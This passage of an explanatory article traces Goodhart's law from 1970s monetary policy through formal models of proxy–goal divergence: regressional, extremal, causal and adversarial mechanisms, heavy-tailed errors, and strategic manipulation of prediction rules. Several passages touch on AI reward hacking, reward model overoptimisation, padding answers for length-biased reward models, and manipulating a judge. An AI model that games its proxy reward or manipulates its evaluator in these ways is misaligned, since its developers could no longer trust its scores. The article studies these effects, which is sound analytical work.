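# Goodhart's law: why proxies diverge from goals, and whether a complete specification prevents it

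## What Goodhart's law says

Goodhart's law is the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The name comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about control of the money supply in 1975. People have since applied it to many other measures, such as school tests, hospital statistics and citation counts. It also matters for artificial intelligence, because developers cannot write down exactly what they want from a system, so they train it on a stand-in reward built from human ratings or automatic checks. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high reward correlates with real quality early in training, but the correlation can break down as training pushes the system into unfamiliar territory.

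### The monetary case

In the early 1970s, central banks wanted lower inflation but could not control it directly. They looked for a quantity that they could influence and that moved with prices, and many chose the money supply, the total of cash and bank deposits in an economy. Statisticians count that total in several ways, some broader than others, and economists call each version a monetary aggregate.

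In the years around 1970, British economists, some of them at the Bank of England, estimated demand-for-money equations, which relate the amount of money that people and firms hold to their incomes and to interest rates. A central bank can use such an equation to control the amount of money only if the relationship is stable. When the bank raises interest rates, money holdings then fall by roughly the amount the equation predicts, and spending and prices should follow. In *Setting monetary objectives* (1983), the Bank of England conceded that the assurance its objectives offered had depended in practice on "some workable degree of stability" between money and income.

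In 1971 the British authorities moved to a new system, competition and credit control, which relied more on interest rates and less on direct limits on bank lending. Goodhart called experience with it "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a 1975 conference paper that became a chapter of a 1984 book. Other countries had similar trouble. According to Goodhart's later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), each country had tended to target whichever monetary aggregate had shown the most stable relationship with incomes up to that date, and by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada reportedly remarked, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." The oil shock, the jump in inflation and the property boom and bust would have disturbed the relationships anyway, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown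 seemed worst for the aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets.

This evidence is suggestive but fairly thin. Published monetary targets were very new in 1975. West Germany had introduced them in late 1974, and the United States, Switzerland and Canada followed in 1975. Part of the pattern could also come from the choice of aggregate. Whichever of several aggregates looks steadiest in past data probably looks that way partly by chance, so it may become less steady even if nobody tries to control it.

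At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart stated what he called "Goodhart's Law", that a regularity seen in statistics "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it in order to control something. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference and published its papers in 1976, lists his paper as the first to mention the law. He has since called the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

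His later explanation has two parts. First, people whose behaviour an authority tries to control have an incentive to change it. This is also the core of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Second, officials who have announced a target want to show that they met it, so they may adjust their own conduct or overlook manipulation by the firms they regulate.

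### How the wording changed

Twenty years later, people were using the law outside monetary economics. Keith Hoskin, in a 1996 book chapter on the history of accountability, stated it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern adapted Hoskin's wording into the version most people now quote. Her example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more it becomes the expected result.

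The short version is a broader claim than Goodhart's, which was about a regularity, meaning a relationship between two quantities. In 1975 the money supply figures became a bad guide to incomes and prices, but they did not become a worse measure of the money supply itself. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, illustrates this difference with two counterexamples to the short version. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and temperature remains a good measure. For anyone trying to eliminate smallpox, the number of infections is a very good measure of success. Davies concludes that the target should be the thing one cares about and not something related to it, but grants that people can still game such a target. Gaming isn't a problem with the thermostat, since nobody gains by warming the sensor instead of the room.

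Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate their programmes, reached a similar conclusion, probably before Goodhart. Campbell's law holds that the more a society uses a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more "corruption pressures" bear on the indicator, and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". That wording dates from the mid-1970s, but the ideas behind it are older. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as experiments*, observed that most administrators prefer to limit evaluation to outcomes they can control. In *Methods for the Experimenting Society*, written in 1971, he treated it as a truism that measurement changes what it measures, and noted that administrators fear evaluation because the methods used to judge a programme can also be used to judge them. Jeff Rodamar has argued that versions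 of the law itself go back to 1969. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says that Campbell reached the idea first and Goodhart later reached it independently.

Campbell's example was the school achievement test. He thought test scores could be valuable indicators as long as teachers aimed at general competence. Once the scores become the goal of teaching, he wrote, they lose their value as indicators and also distort the education. The popular adage covers only the first of these two harms.

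### Three claims in one adage

A few terms help to pull the claims apart. The goal, written G, is what someone actually wants. The proxy, written M, is the measure that they optimise in its place. The discrepancy, written with the Greek letter ξ (xi), is the difference between them:

M = G + ξ

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) sets up the problem in this form. Optimisation pressure is how strongly someone selects or changes options to raise M. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models it as a threshold. A regulator permits only those states of a system in which M is at least some value c, and increases the pressure by raising c. A university applies such a threshold when it admits every applicant above a cut-off mark. A school that changes its teaching to raise its results also exerts pressure, but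 by changing the options rather than selecting among them.

With these terms, the adage breaks up into three claims:

- **Loss of information:** an observer can infer less about G from M than before.
- **Loss of benefit:** raising M further no longer raises G.
- **Harm:** raising M further lowers G.

Writers have used Goodhart's name for all of them. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation collapses the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, which is a loss of information. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) take the law to predict that optimising an imperfect proxy beyond some critical point worsens performance on the true objective, which is harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak law, where over-optimising is useless, from a strong law, where it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and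 Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign grade.

An invented example shows how the claims differ. Suppose a school's goal is its pupils' knowledge and the proxy is their score on a yearly test, both measured from 0 to 100. The school takes the following steps in order, and the figures are averages over all pupils.

| What the school does | Score (M) | Knowledge (G) | Discrepancy (ξ) |
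|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches as usual | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Sets more homework and coaches some pupils in test technique | 72 | 66 | 6 |
| Uses idle time in the morning for more coaching | 80 | 66 | 14 |
| Replaces laboratory work with test drill | 85 | 61 | 24 |

After the homework and the first coaching, the scores are less informative, because a coached pupil can now beat an uncoached one who knows more. The pupils have still learned something, so the pressure on scores has done some good. The extra coaching in idle time raises scores by eight points but adds no knowledge, and its only harm is the wasted mornings. The pursuit of higher scores reduces what the pupils know only when drill replaces laboratory work.

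Pursuing a proxy can also do harm when the proxy loses no information. Suppose the school considers music part of the education it wants to give, but cancels music for everyone to make room for tested subjects. If every pupil loses the same amount of education, the scores still rank the pupils exactly as well as they did before, so a statistician who checked only the correlation between pupils' scores and their education would find nothing wrong.

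Evidence that a measure has lost information is weak evidence that pursuing it made the outcome worse. Goodhart reported in 1975 that relationships that had held in the data stopped holding, which is a loss of information. This does not establish that pursuing monetary targets made inflation worse than it would otherwise have been.

### Correlates and components

Test scores usually rise and fall with knowledge, because pupils who know more answer more questions correctly, but they are not part of it. Other proxies are part of the goal itself. In an October 2025 discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, a commenter with the username AnthonyMouse proposed calling these "components" and gave the speed of a spaceship as an example. A spaceship needs more than speed, but distances in space are so large that a slow ship is of little use, so speed is one of the actual requirements. The commenter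 contrasted this with a measure used to detect discrimination in hiring, which compares each race's share of an occupation with its share of the population. Those shares can differ for other reasons, so a gap between them is only a sign of discrimination.

The two kinds of measure fail in different ways. A correlate may be misaligned, meaning that it can change without the goal changing. A component is incomplete, so more of it is better only if all else stays equal, which it does not when people optimize for that component alone. For example, engineers who care only about speed will eventually cut weight from the shielding. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* similarly distinguishes a correlated proxy, which depends on features that need not matter in themselves, from a subset proxy, which depends on only some of the features that make up the goal.

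The equation M = G + ξ describes both examples. For the test, ξ consists of luck on the day, coaching and everything else besides knowledge that affects scores. For the spaceship, suppose that the goal is the sum of speed, safety and range, each on a suitable scale, and that the proxy is speed alone. Then ξ equals minus the sum of safety and range. Unlike random noise, this discrepancy consists of things that somebody wants, with the sign reversed, and a designer can raise the proxy by increasing ξ.

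A misaligned correlate needs to be replaced with a measure closer to the goal, while a measure that covers only one component of the goal needs the missing components added. Many real measures need both repairs, because decision-makers still rely on some instrument to measure each component. For example, speed is part of what makes a spaceship good, and the figure on the display is a correlate of speed.

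### Four mechanisms and a proposed way out

How optimisation pulls a proxy away from its goal is a further matter. Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms, which he and Manheim then worked out in more detail:

- **Regressional:** choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect proxy also chooses for the error in it, so the applicants with the best marks are on average a little less able than their marks suggest.
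- **Extremal:** pressure on the proxy moves the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a rule that more homework means more learning, true at one hour a night, is taken to seven.
- **Causal:** the regulator's own action breaks the connection between proxy and goal, the plainest case being a teacher who alters the marks.
- **Adversarial:** some other agent, with different aims, exploits the regulator's reliance on the proxy, as a school might by encouraging its weakest pupils to stay at home on the day of the test.

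These types often occur together. The monetary case, as Goodhart later explained it, had a strong adversarial element because banks and borrowers adjusted to the new regime. Manheim and Garrabrant also place Campbell's law closest to the adversarial type. They consider the regressional effect the simplest and most fundamental, since any inexact measure produces it.

AnthonyMouse, a commenter, suggested that a person could escape Goodhart's law by listing and targeting every component of a goal, but added that nobody can do this because there are too many. In practice, many components are satisfied without being targeted, and it may be enough to list those that are both important and hard to satisfy, provided that the person who sets the target also has to meet it. Another user, godelski, replied that Goodhart's law can't be escaped this way even for simple physical quantities, because no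 instrument measures length directly.

That disagreement is partly about what people can write down and measure. The underlying question is whether a specification that named everything that matters would, in principle, avoid all four mechanisms.

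## Selecting on a measure that contains error

Even if a specification named everything that matters, someone would still have to judge how much of it each option provides, and those judgements would contain error. Choosing the option with the highest score therefore also selects for error. This regressional mechanism operates even when nobody cheats and the specification leaves nothing out.

### The best of a hundred

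Suppose a committee can admit one of 100 applicants. Their ability, G, follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1. Each applicant's mark, M, is their ability plus an error, ξ. The error follows the same curve and is independent of ability, so able applicants are no luckier than the rest.

If the committee could see ability directly, the best applicant would have an ability of about 2.51 on average, the expected maximum of 100 draws from this curve. But the committee sees only marks. The variances of independent quantities add up, so marks have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, and the top mark averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Ability and error have the same distribution and count equally towards the mark, so the winner's ability and error each average half of that, or about 1.77.

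The marks were still useful, since an applicant drawn at random would have an ability of 0 on average. Choosing the best of 100 applicants by mark is as good as choosing the best of 16 by true ability.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the general formula for bell curves. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores, κ the expected maximum of K draws from a standard bell curve, and h² the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences. The best of K options then scores σκ above the average, of which h²σκ is real and (1 − h²)σκ is error. For 100 options whose true values have a variance of 1, the formula gives these averages:

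| Variance of the error | Winning score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 0.25 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 1.12 |

A noisier measure produces a more impressive winning score and a worse winner.

AI developers routinely make this kind of selection. In best-of-n sampling, which OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes, a language model writes n answers to a question and the developer keeps the one that scores highest on the proxy. The selection pressure grows only with the logarithm of n. In the example with equal variances, going from 100 options to 10,000 raises the winning score from 3.55 to about 5.45 and the winner's true value from 1.77 to about 2.72. The true value rises even though the score overstates it by more. *Constructing Goodhart*, a forum post on how to model the law, quotes the advice that if a proxy is the goal plus unrelated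 noise of roughly constant size, one should still maximise it as hard as possible, so a model in which optimisation does harm needs some further assumption.

The same arithmetic explains regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. If the winning applicant sat a second exam of the same kind, the new error would average zero, so the expected mark would be 1.77 instead of 3.55, even though the applicant had not changed. Animal breeders have long used a version of this calculation. If they breed from animals that exceed the herd's average on some trait by S, they expect the offspring to exceed it by h²S, where h² is the heritable share of the variation.

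### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen project will on average be worth less than its estimate. In the paper's example, three projects are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker overestimates the chosen project's value by 0.85 on average.

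The disappointment shrinks when the projects' true values differ more, because a clearly superior project tends to win whether or not its estimate was lucky. When the true values lie one standard error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the analyst picks the best project 73% of the time. At two standard errors apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, because those first printed were too low.

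As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards what the analyst would have expected before seeing it, and moves less reliable estimates further. In the example of the 100 applicants, this means halving every mark. The committee would then have the right expectation of the winner's ability, but would still choose the same person, because halving every mark doesn't change their order.

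The adjustment can change which project looks best when some estimates are more precise than others. Suppose true values again have mean 0 and variance 1. One project has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4, and another has an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.25. The adjusted values are 0.6 and 1.6, so the project with the lower estimate is the better choice. When precise and imprecise measurements are ranked together without adjustment, the imprecise ones tend to be at the top.

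The adjustment requires the analyst to know how widely the true values and the errors vary. An analyst who doesn't know this can measure the winner again with fresh data. Hu and Tang tested how much difference that makes in systems where a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, which the system scored on a fixed set of test questions. It kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang then compared the final scores with accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. When the system selected on 16 questions, the final score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the overstatement was 1 to 5 points. On one task, sorting bank customers' queries, the average reported gain with 16 questions was 12.5 points, but real accuracy had not improved. Scoring the first and last versions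 on 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average, though a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

These experiments also illustrate how noise alone could do harm. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace. If every proposed change is slightly harmful, only luck determines which ones pass, and performance drifts down even though each accepted change appears to be a gain. Selecting from such a pool does no worse than picking from it at random, but it can do worse than keeping the current version. Hu and Tang derive this drift for the case where each round uses fresh questions. Their early runs, which reused questions, showed an apparent loss, but it did not recur in their larger preregistered study, so the evidence for the drift in practice is weak.

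Fresh data also has limits. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model predicts outcomes accurately overall and the analyst splits the data properly, but the treatment the model recommends achieves nothing. The recommended treatment comes from a region with few observations, where the model's errors are largest. A second sample drawn the same way has just as few observations there.

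### Thin and heavy tails

In the bell-curve example, harder selection always helps because extreme values of a normal distribution are very rare. Thomas and Kwa note in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) that among draws at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% reach five. An option with a very high score therefore most likely has both a fairly high true value and a fairly large error. If G and ξ both have variance 1, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to come from a true value of 5 and an error of 5 as from a true value of 10 and an error of 0.

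Heavy-tailed distributions behave differently. In these, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. The standard example is a power law, whose density is proportional to x^−β, with a smaller β giving a heavier tail. Suppose the goal G and the error ξ are both at least 1 and follow power laws with β = 3.5. A score of 10 is then about 36 times as likely to consist of 9 and 1 as of 5 and 5. Very high scores come almost entirely from the goal or almost entirely from the error, and if the error has the heavier tail, they come from the error.

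Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a paper mainly about a penalty used in AI training, proved what happens in the limit when the error is independent of the goal. They consider all options whose proxy exceeds a threshold, and let the threshold rise:

- If the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the average goal value of the selected options returns to the average of all options. Extreme selection achieves nothing.
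- If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value of the selected options grows without limit.

If the error is independent of the goal value, selecting options that measure above a threshold cannot do worse on average than choosing at random. An option with a higher goal value needs less luck to pass the threshold, so it passes at least as often as one with a lower value.

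El-Mhamdi and Hoang study what happens as selection approaches such limits, also mostly with independent errors. They keep the top fraction of options ranked by M, then calculate the average of G and the correlation between G and M among those options. In one case, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. As selection tightens in this case, the average goal value rises, then falls sharply and ends up back at the average for all options.

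This happens because the advantage of good options fades as the threshold rises. If the error has β = 3.5, an option with G = 1 is 5.7 times as likely to score above 2 as an option with G = 0, because it needs an error above 1 rather than above 2. To score above 11, the two options need errors above 10 and above 11 respectively, and the better one is only 1.27 times as likely to score that high. At a threshold of 101, the ratio is 1.03.

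As the average goal value of the selected options falls, the correlation between goal and proxy among them becomes negative. An option with a low goal value needs a larger error to pass, and power-law errors that exceed a larger minimum also exceed it by a larger margin on average. The worst options that pass therefore tend to have the highest proxy scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive from this a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. If the correlation between goal and proxy over all options is 0.9 and the error has a heavy tail, selecting less than the top 49% can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The limit for normal errors is far looser, and with a correlation of 0.99 it allows selection down to about one option in 50 billion.

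The warning does not apply to every heavy-tailed error. If the goal also follows a power law and has the heavier tail, the proxy improves with selection, and its correlation with the goal among the selected options approaches 1. Even when the error has the heavier tail, the harm can appear only under very strong selection. In one example, it appears only when selection reaches about one option in four million.

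### Benign, weak and strong

The two papers that grade the severity of Goodhart's law use the same words differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang go mainly by the correlation among the selected options. The law is weak if that correlation is near zero and strong if it is negative. They add an infinite grade, in which the average goal value falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi also consider where the average goal value ends up as the threshold rises:

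- **No Goodhart:** the correlation stays positive, and the average goal value approaches its maximum.
- **Benign:** the correlation goes to zero, but the average goal value still approaches its maximum.
- **Weak:** the average goal value stays below some level short of the maximum.
- **Strong:** the average goal value approaches its minimum.

As written, the condition for weak also covers every strong case. The table applies both sets of definitions to three combinations with independent errors.

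| Goal | Error | Average goal value as selection tightens | 2024 definitions | 2025 definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Rises without limit | Weak | Benign |
| Even between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then stays level | Weak | Weak |
| Even between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to 0.5 | Strong | Weak |

When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the proxy becomes less informative among high-scoring options, but selecting for higher scores still improves the goal on average. Options that pass a high threshold mostly lie just above it, so their scores are almost equal while their goal values still differ. A university that admits only applicants with marks between 95 and 97 will find that marks barely predict which students do well later. Those students may still be much better than the applicants it turned away, so the weak correlation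 is not evidence that the cut-off was a mistake.

In the power-law case, selecting past the peak gives worse results than milder selection, but on average no worse than choosing at random. Under the 2025 definitions, the strong form therefore requires an error that depends on the goal, because with an independent error the average goal value of the selected options cannot fall below the average for all options.

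### Errors that depend on the goal

Such dependence is probably common. One reader of Thomas and Kwa's post objected that independent noise is a poor model of the failures people worry about. If a research proposal cleverly manipulates its judge, the usual relationship between rating and quality no longer holds. Thomas and Kwa also doubt that the errors are independent, because more complicated plans tend to have larger effects and be harder to evaluate.

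Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption. In the simpler of their two cases, G and ξ are jointly normal with mean 0. Write a for the variance of G, b for the variance of ξ and c for their covariance, which is negative if larger errors tend to go with lower goal values. For a high threshold m, the average goal value of the selected options is then approximately

E[G | M > m] ≈ m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

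The formula follows because, for normal distributions, the expected value of G at a given score is that score times the covariance of G and M, divided by the variance of M. Since M = G + ξ, the covariance is a + c and the variance is a + b + 2c. Most options that pass a high threshold score only just above it, so their average score is close to m. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the formula gives m/2, as in the applicant example.

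The sign of the result depends on a + c. Suppose an editor wants accurate articles and selects them by clicks. The error is the appeal of sensational writing. Accuracy has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 4. More sensational articles tend to be less accurate, with a covariance of −1.5. The formula then gives −0.25m, so the harder the editor selects for clicks, the less accurate the chosen articles become. Here a + b + 2c equals 2, so the scores have the same distribution as the applicants' marks, and nobody could distinguish the two cases by the scores alone. The top-scoring of 100 articles again scores 3.55 on average, but its accuracy averages about −0.89, whereas the top-scoring applicant's ability averaged 1.77.

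Thin tails alone therefore do not prevent harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe the normal case as benign, but they state their result for a goal that varies more than the error, which rules out a negative a + c. Their proof does not need this condition, so the formula also covers the harmful case.

This kind of harm is easy to detect if someone can observe the goal. When a + c is negative, goal and proxy are negatively correlated even before any selection. In the example, the correlation over all articles is about −0.35, so an editor who checked the accuracy of a random sample would see that clicks were a bad guide. If goal and proxy are jointly normal and start with a positive correlation, no amount of selection makes the proxy harmful.

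A high initial correlation gives less assurance when the tails are heavier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm with 100,000 randomly drawn settings. The goal was the satisfaction of a user whose tastes shift towards whatever they have been shown, and the proxy underestimated that shift. Goal and proxy had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score scored 986 on the goal, while the best setting scored 56,539. They present this as an illustration, not as strong evidence about real systems.

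They also proved that the average goal value can fall without limit as selection tightens. In their worst case, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so it looks harmless by the usual checks. But its tail is heavier for worse options, so extreme scores come more and more from very bad options.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case has a heavy-tailed error and a goal that cannot fall below 0. The goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The error is at least η, and for an option with goal value g, the chance that it exceeds x is exp(−g((x/η)^(β−1) − 1)). A large error is thus extremely unlikely unless g is close to 0. Over all options together, the error follows a power law, and its chance of exceeding x is (η/x)^(β−1). For a high threshold they find

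E[G | M > m] ≈ (η/m)^(β−1)

This goes to 0, the minimum, so it is the strong form. It falls faster when β is larger, so a lighter tail makes the outcome worse. With η = 1 and a threshold of 100, the average goal value is about 0.0001 for β = 3 and about 0.000001 for β = 4. An error of 100 is rarer when the tail is lighter, and only options with an even lower goal value have a realistic chance of an error that large.

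However, this comparison holds the threshold fixed, and fewer options pass it when the tail is lighter. For high thresholds, the fraction of options that pass and the average goal value are both about (η/m)^(β−1). Selecting the top one in 10,000 therefore gives an average goal value of about 0.0001 whatever β is. A lighter tail makes the goal value fall faster as the threshold rises, but not as the selected fraction shrinks.

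### Which case applies

In practice, people rarely know the shape of these tails. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that for general-purpose AI nobody can know it in advance, because the discrepancy can't be calculated without writing down the goal, which nobody can do. They consider the strong form a plausible default, since the discrepancy can grow in any of the many respects the proxy leaves open, and they conclude that developers need to limit optimisation.

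The uncertainty is real, but the theorems don't establish that default. They show that the outcome depends on the tails and on how the error varies with the goal, but not which combination is typical. Kwa and colleagues found a little evidence on the other side when they examined two reward models, which are models trained to predict human judgements of an AI system's answers. The scores were consistent with light tails, which suggests that the errors have light tails too. But the researchers think the errors are probably not independent of quality, and light tails guarantee little without independence.

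If someone can measure the goal, or a good substitute for it, on some of the selected options, they can plot its average against the amount of selection. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) did this for reward models. The curve covers only the amounts of selection tried. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example where harm begins at one option in four million, a test with a million options would probably have found nothing wrong.

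## When acting on a measure breaks its link to the goal

Averaging many readings removes luck from a measurement, which weakens the regressional effect. It doesn't help with the other three mechanisms, in which optimisation changes the proxy's relationship with the goal even if the proxy is measured perfectly.

### Outside the observed range

Extremal failures happen when optimisation pushes a system into conditions that nobody has observed. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes, one of which is a formula that is too simple. Suppose that h hours of homework a night add 10h − h² points to a pupil's knowledge, and that schools have only set between zero and two hours. The straight line 8h + 0.5 fits this range to within half a point. At seven hours the line predicts a gain of 56.5 points, but the true gain is 21, the same as from three hours. Very accurate data from the usual range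 would reveal the slight curve, but an analyst has little reason to model it when it barely affects predictions there.

The other cause is a change of regime, where the formula holds in the usual range but a different process operates beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is wind speed, which increases with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer. Better data from within that layer would not help someone who wants to build above it.

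*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional mechanism to interpolation and the extremal mechanism to extrapolation. It describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate because they involve a sharp change in behaviour. Choosing basketball players by height can fail in both ways. The tallest professional player is rarely the best, but tall people are still better at basketball than average, so this failure is regressional. The failure would be extremal with someone like Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, who needed leg braces to walk.

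A limit on what is possible can also reverse the relationship between proxy and goal. Suppose the proxy M and the goal G follow bell curves with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Without a limit, selecting for a higher proxy score would always raise the average goal value. Now suppose that M² + G² cannot exceed 25. The average goal value is about 2.4 for options with a proxy score of 3 and about 2.6 at a score of 4, but it falls to about 2.0 at 4.5. An option can reach the maximum score of 5 only if its goal value is 0. Hardly any options lie near the limit, so the overall correlation does not reveal the reversal.

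Fronsdal's *A Model of Goodhart's Law* defines the extremal mechanism by comparing the direction in which the proxy rises fastest with the direction in which the goal rises fastest. A small enough step in the proxy's direction raises the goal if the angle between the two directions is below 90 degrees and lowers it if the angle is above 90 degrees. Fronsdal trained a small neural network on ten noisy data points. Its error on new data fell for the first ten rounds of training, then began to rise at about the time the angle passed 90 degrees. The network was partly fitting noise, so this example is arguably regressional as well.

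### Selecting and intervening

Causal failures depend on the difference between choosing an option that already has a high proxy score and changing an option to give it one. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned to score long answers higher because informative answers tend to be both long and good. Suppose quality is informativeness plus unrelated influences, length is informativeness plus other unrelated influences, and informativeness and each set of influences have variance 1. Answers that happen to be 2 units longer than average are then 1 unit better on average. Padding an answer by 2 units doesn't change its quality, while making it 2 units more informative raises both its length and its quality by 2.

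Manheim and Garrabrant draw three causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. X stands for some third factor:

- **Shared cause (X → G and X → M):** Raising X raises both goal and proxy. Raising M alone leaves the goal unchanged, as with the padded answer.
- **Intermediary (G → X → M):** An infection raises a patient's temperature, which raises the thermometer reading. Curing the infection brings down the reading too. A drug that only reduces fever also brings down the reading, but the infection remains.
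- **Metric manipulation (G → M, with someone setting M directly):** A nurse writes a normal temperature on the chart. Only treating the patient would help.

Changing the proxy directly works if the proxy causally affects the goal. For example, if a school uses hours of teaching as a proxy for learning, and extra teaching makes pupils learn more, adding hours is a good policy.

Even an intervention that improves the goal can make the proxy less informative. Suppose a teacher drills general test technique until every pupil has mastered it. Scores on two different tests may both rise, but they will probably correlate less than before, because pupils no longer differ in a skill that affects both.

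Some causal failures come from mistaking a correlation for a cause. Manheim describes a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, so the teacher gives marks for asking questions. Pupils then ask questions that get in the way of learning. But Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal failures can also happen without any misunderstanding. An engineer may know exactly how wind speed varies across a region, but building many windmills there changes the wind.

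### The Lucas critique

Most relationships in economics depend on people's decisions. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that this undermined the usual way of evaluating policy. Economists predicted a new policy's effects using equations estimated from past data, but those equations summarised choices people had made with the old policy in mind. A new policy may change which choices are best for them, and the equations then change too.

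The standard example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment is normally 5%, and falls by half a point for every point by which inflation exceeds what people expected when they agreed on wages. As long as inflation varies around 2%, people expect 2%, and the data fit this equation:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

A government that trusts the equation might aim for 8% inflation to get unemployment down to 2%. But once people expect 8%, they agree on higher wages and unemployment returns to 5%. The equation was accurate under the old policy, so better statistics from that period would not have prevented the mistake.

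Nobody in this example deceives the government or tries to defeat its policy, so the Lucas critique covers more than cheating. It does not imply that every regularity will fail, since how far a relationship shifts depends on how strongly the policy affects people's choices.

The remedy is to model the choices themselves, including what people want, what they know and what they would give up for each option. An analyst can then work out how people would respond to an untried policy.

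### When people know the rule

People can also exploit a rule deliberately. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions of this adversarial mechanism. In the first, a regulator selects among options that someone else has prepared. Suppose a ministry buys the teaching materials that raise test scores most, and scores reflect both learning and coaching. A publisher seeking profit can develop materials that are profitable and heavy on coaching. Profit and coaching are then correlated in the materials the ministry buys, even if they are unrelated across all possible materials.

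In the second version, the regulator rewards people according to the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about colonial India. British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. Nobody had a reason to breed cobras before the reward, so earlier data on cobra deaths would not have revealed the problem.

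Fronsdal argues that the adversarial type is not a separate mechanism, because an adversary works through the others. Manheim and Garrabrant also say that agents can produce any of the earlier effects. Adversaries still matter in practice, because people who would gain from a gap in a rule look for it. A gap that would rarely matter by chance can then become important.

### Fitting a rule that people will try to beat

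*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), co-written by the economist the law is named after, applies the remedy for the Lucas critique to prediction rules. In its model, a statistician has unmanipulated past data on an outcome, such as loan repayment, and on features that predict it. The statistician fits a linear rule and publishes it. Future applicants then alter their features to get a more favorable prediction, which takes effort or money but doesn't affect the outcome.

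Take a single feature x with coefficient b, so that each extra unit of x raises the prediction by b. Suppose that exaggerating x by an amount a costs the applicant (c/2)a². The applicant's net gain is

ba − (c/2)a²

which is greatest when a = b/c. The prediction is then too high by b²/c, and the applicant has spent b²/(2c). With b = 2 and c = 4, everyone exaggerates by half a unit, every prediction is 1 too high, and each applicant has spent 0.5.

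Larger coefficients therefore encourage more manipulation. Statisticians often shrink coefficients anyway to keep a rule from fitting noise in the training data. Ridge regression, for example, limits the sum of the squared coefficients. If every feature has the same quadratic cost, the bias from manipulation is that sum divided by c, so shrinking the coefficients also reduces the bias. Hennessy and Goodhart regard this as a rough remedy.

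A statistician who knows the costs can do better. In the example, everyone exaggerates by the same amount, so the statistician can subtract 1 from every prediction to remove the bias and keep the coefficient at 2.

The correction is different if the cost depends on the size of the exaggeration relative to x. Suppose the cost is (c/2)(a/x)²x. Applicants then report x(1 + b/c), so those with a larger x exaggerate more, and the statistician has to lower the coefficient. The new coefficient, b′, must satisfy

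b′(1 + b′/c) = 2

With c = 4, b′ is about 1.46. Applicants report about 1.37x, so the prediction is 2x, which is correct. For some coefficients and costs, the corresponding equation has no solution.

Hennessy and Goodhart generalise this into a procedure for fitting a rule:

1. Choose candidate coefficients.
2. Alter the past data in the way that people would have altered their features if they had faced those coefficients.
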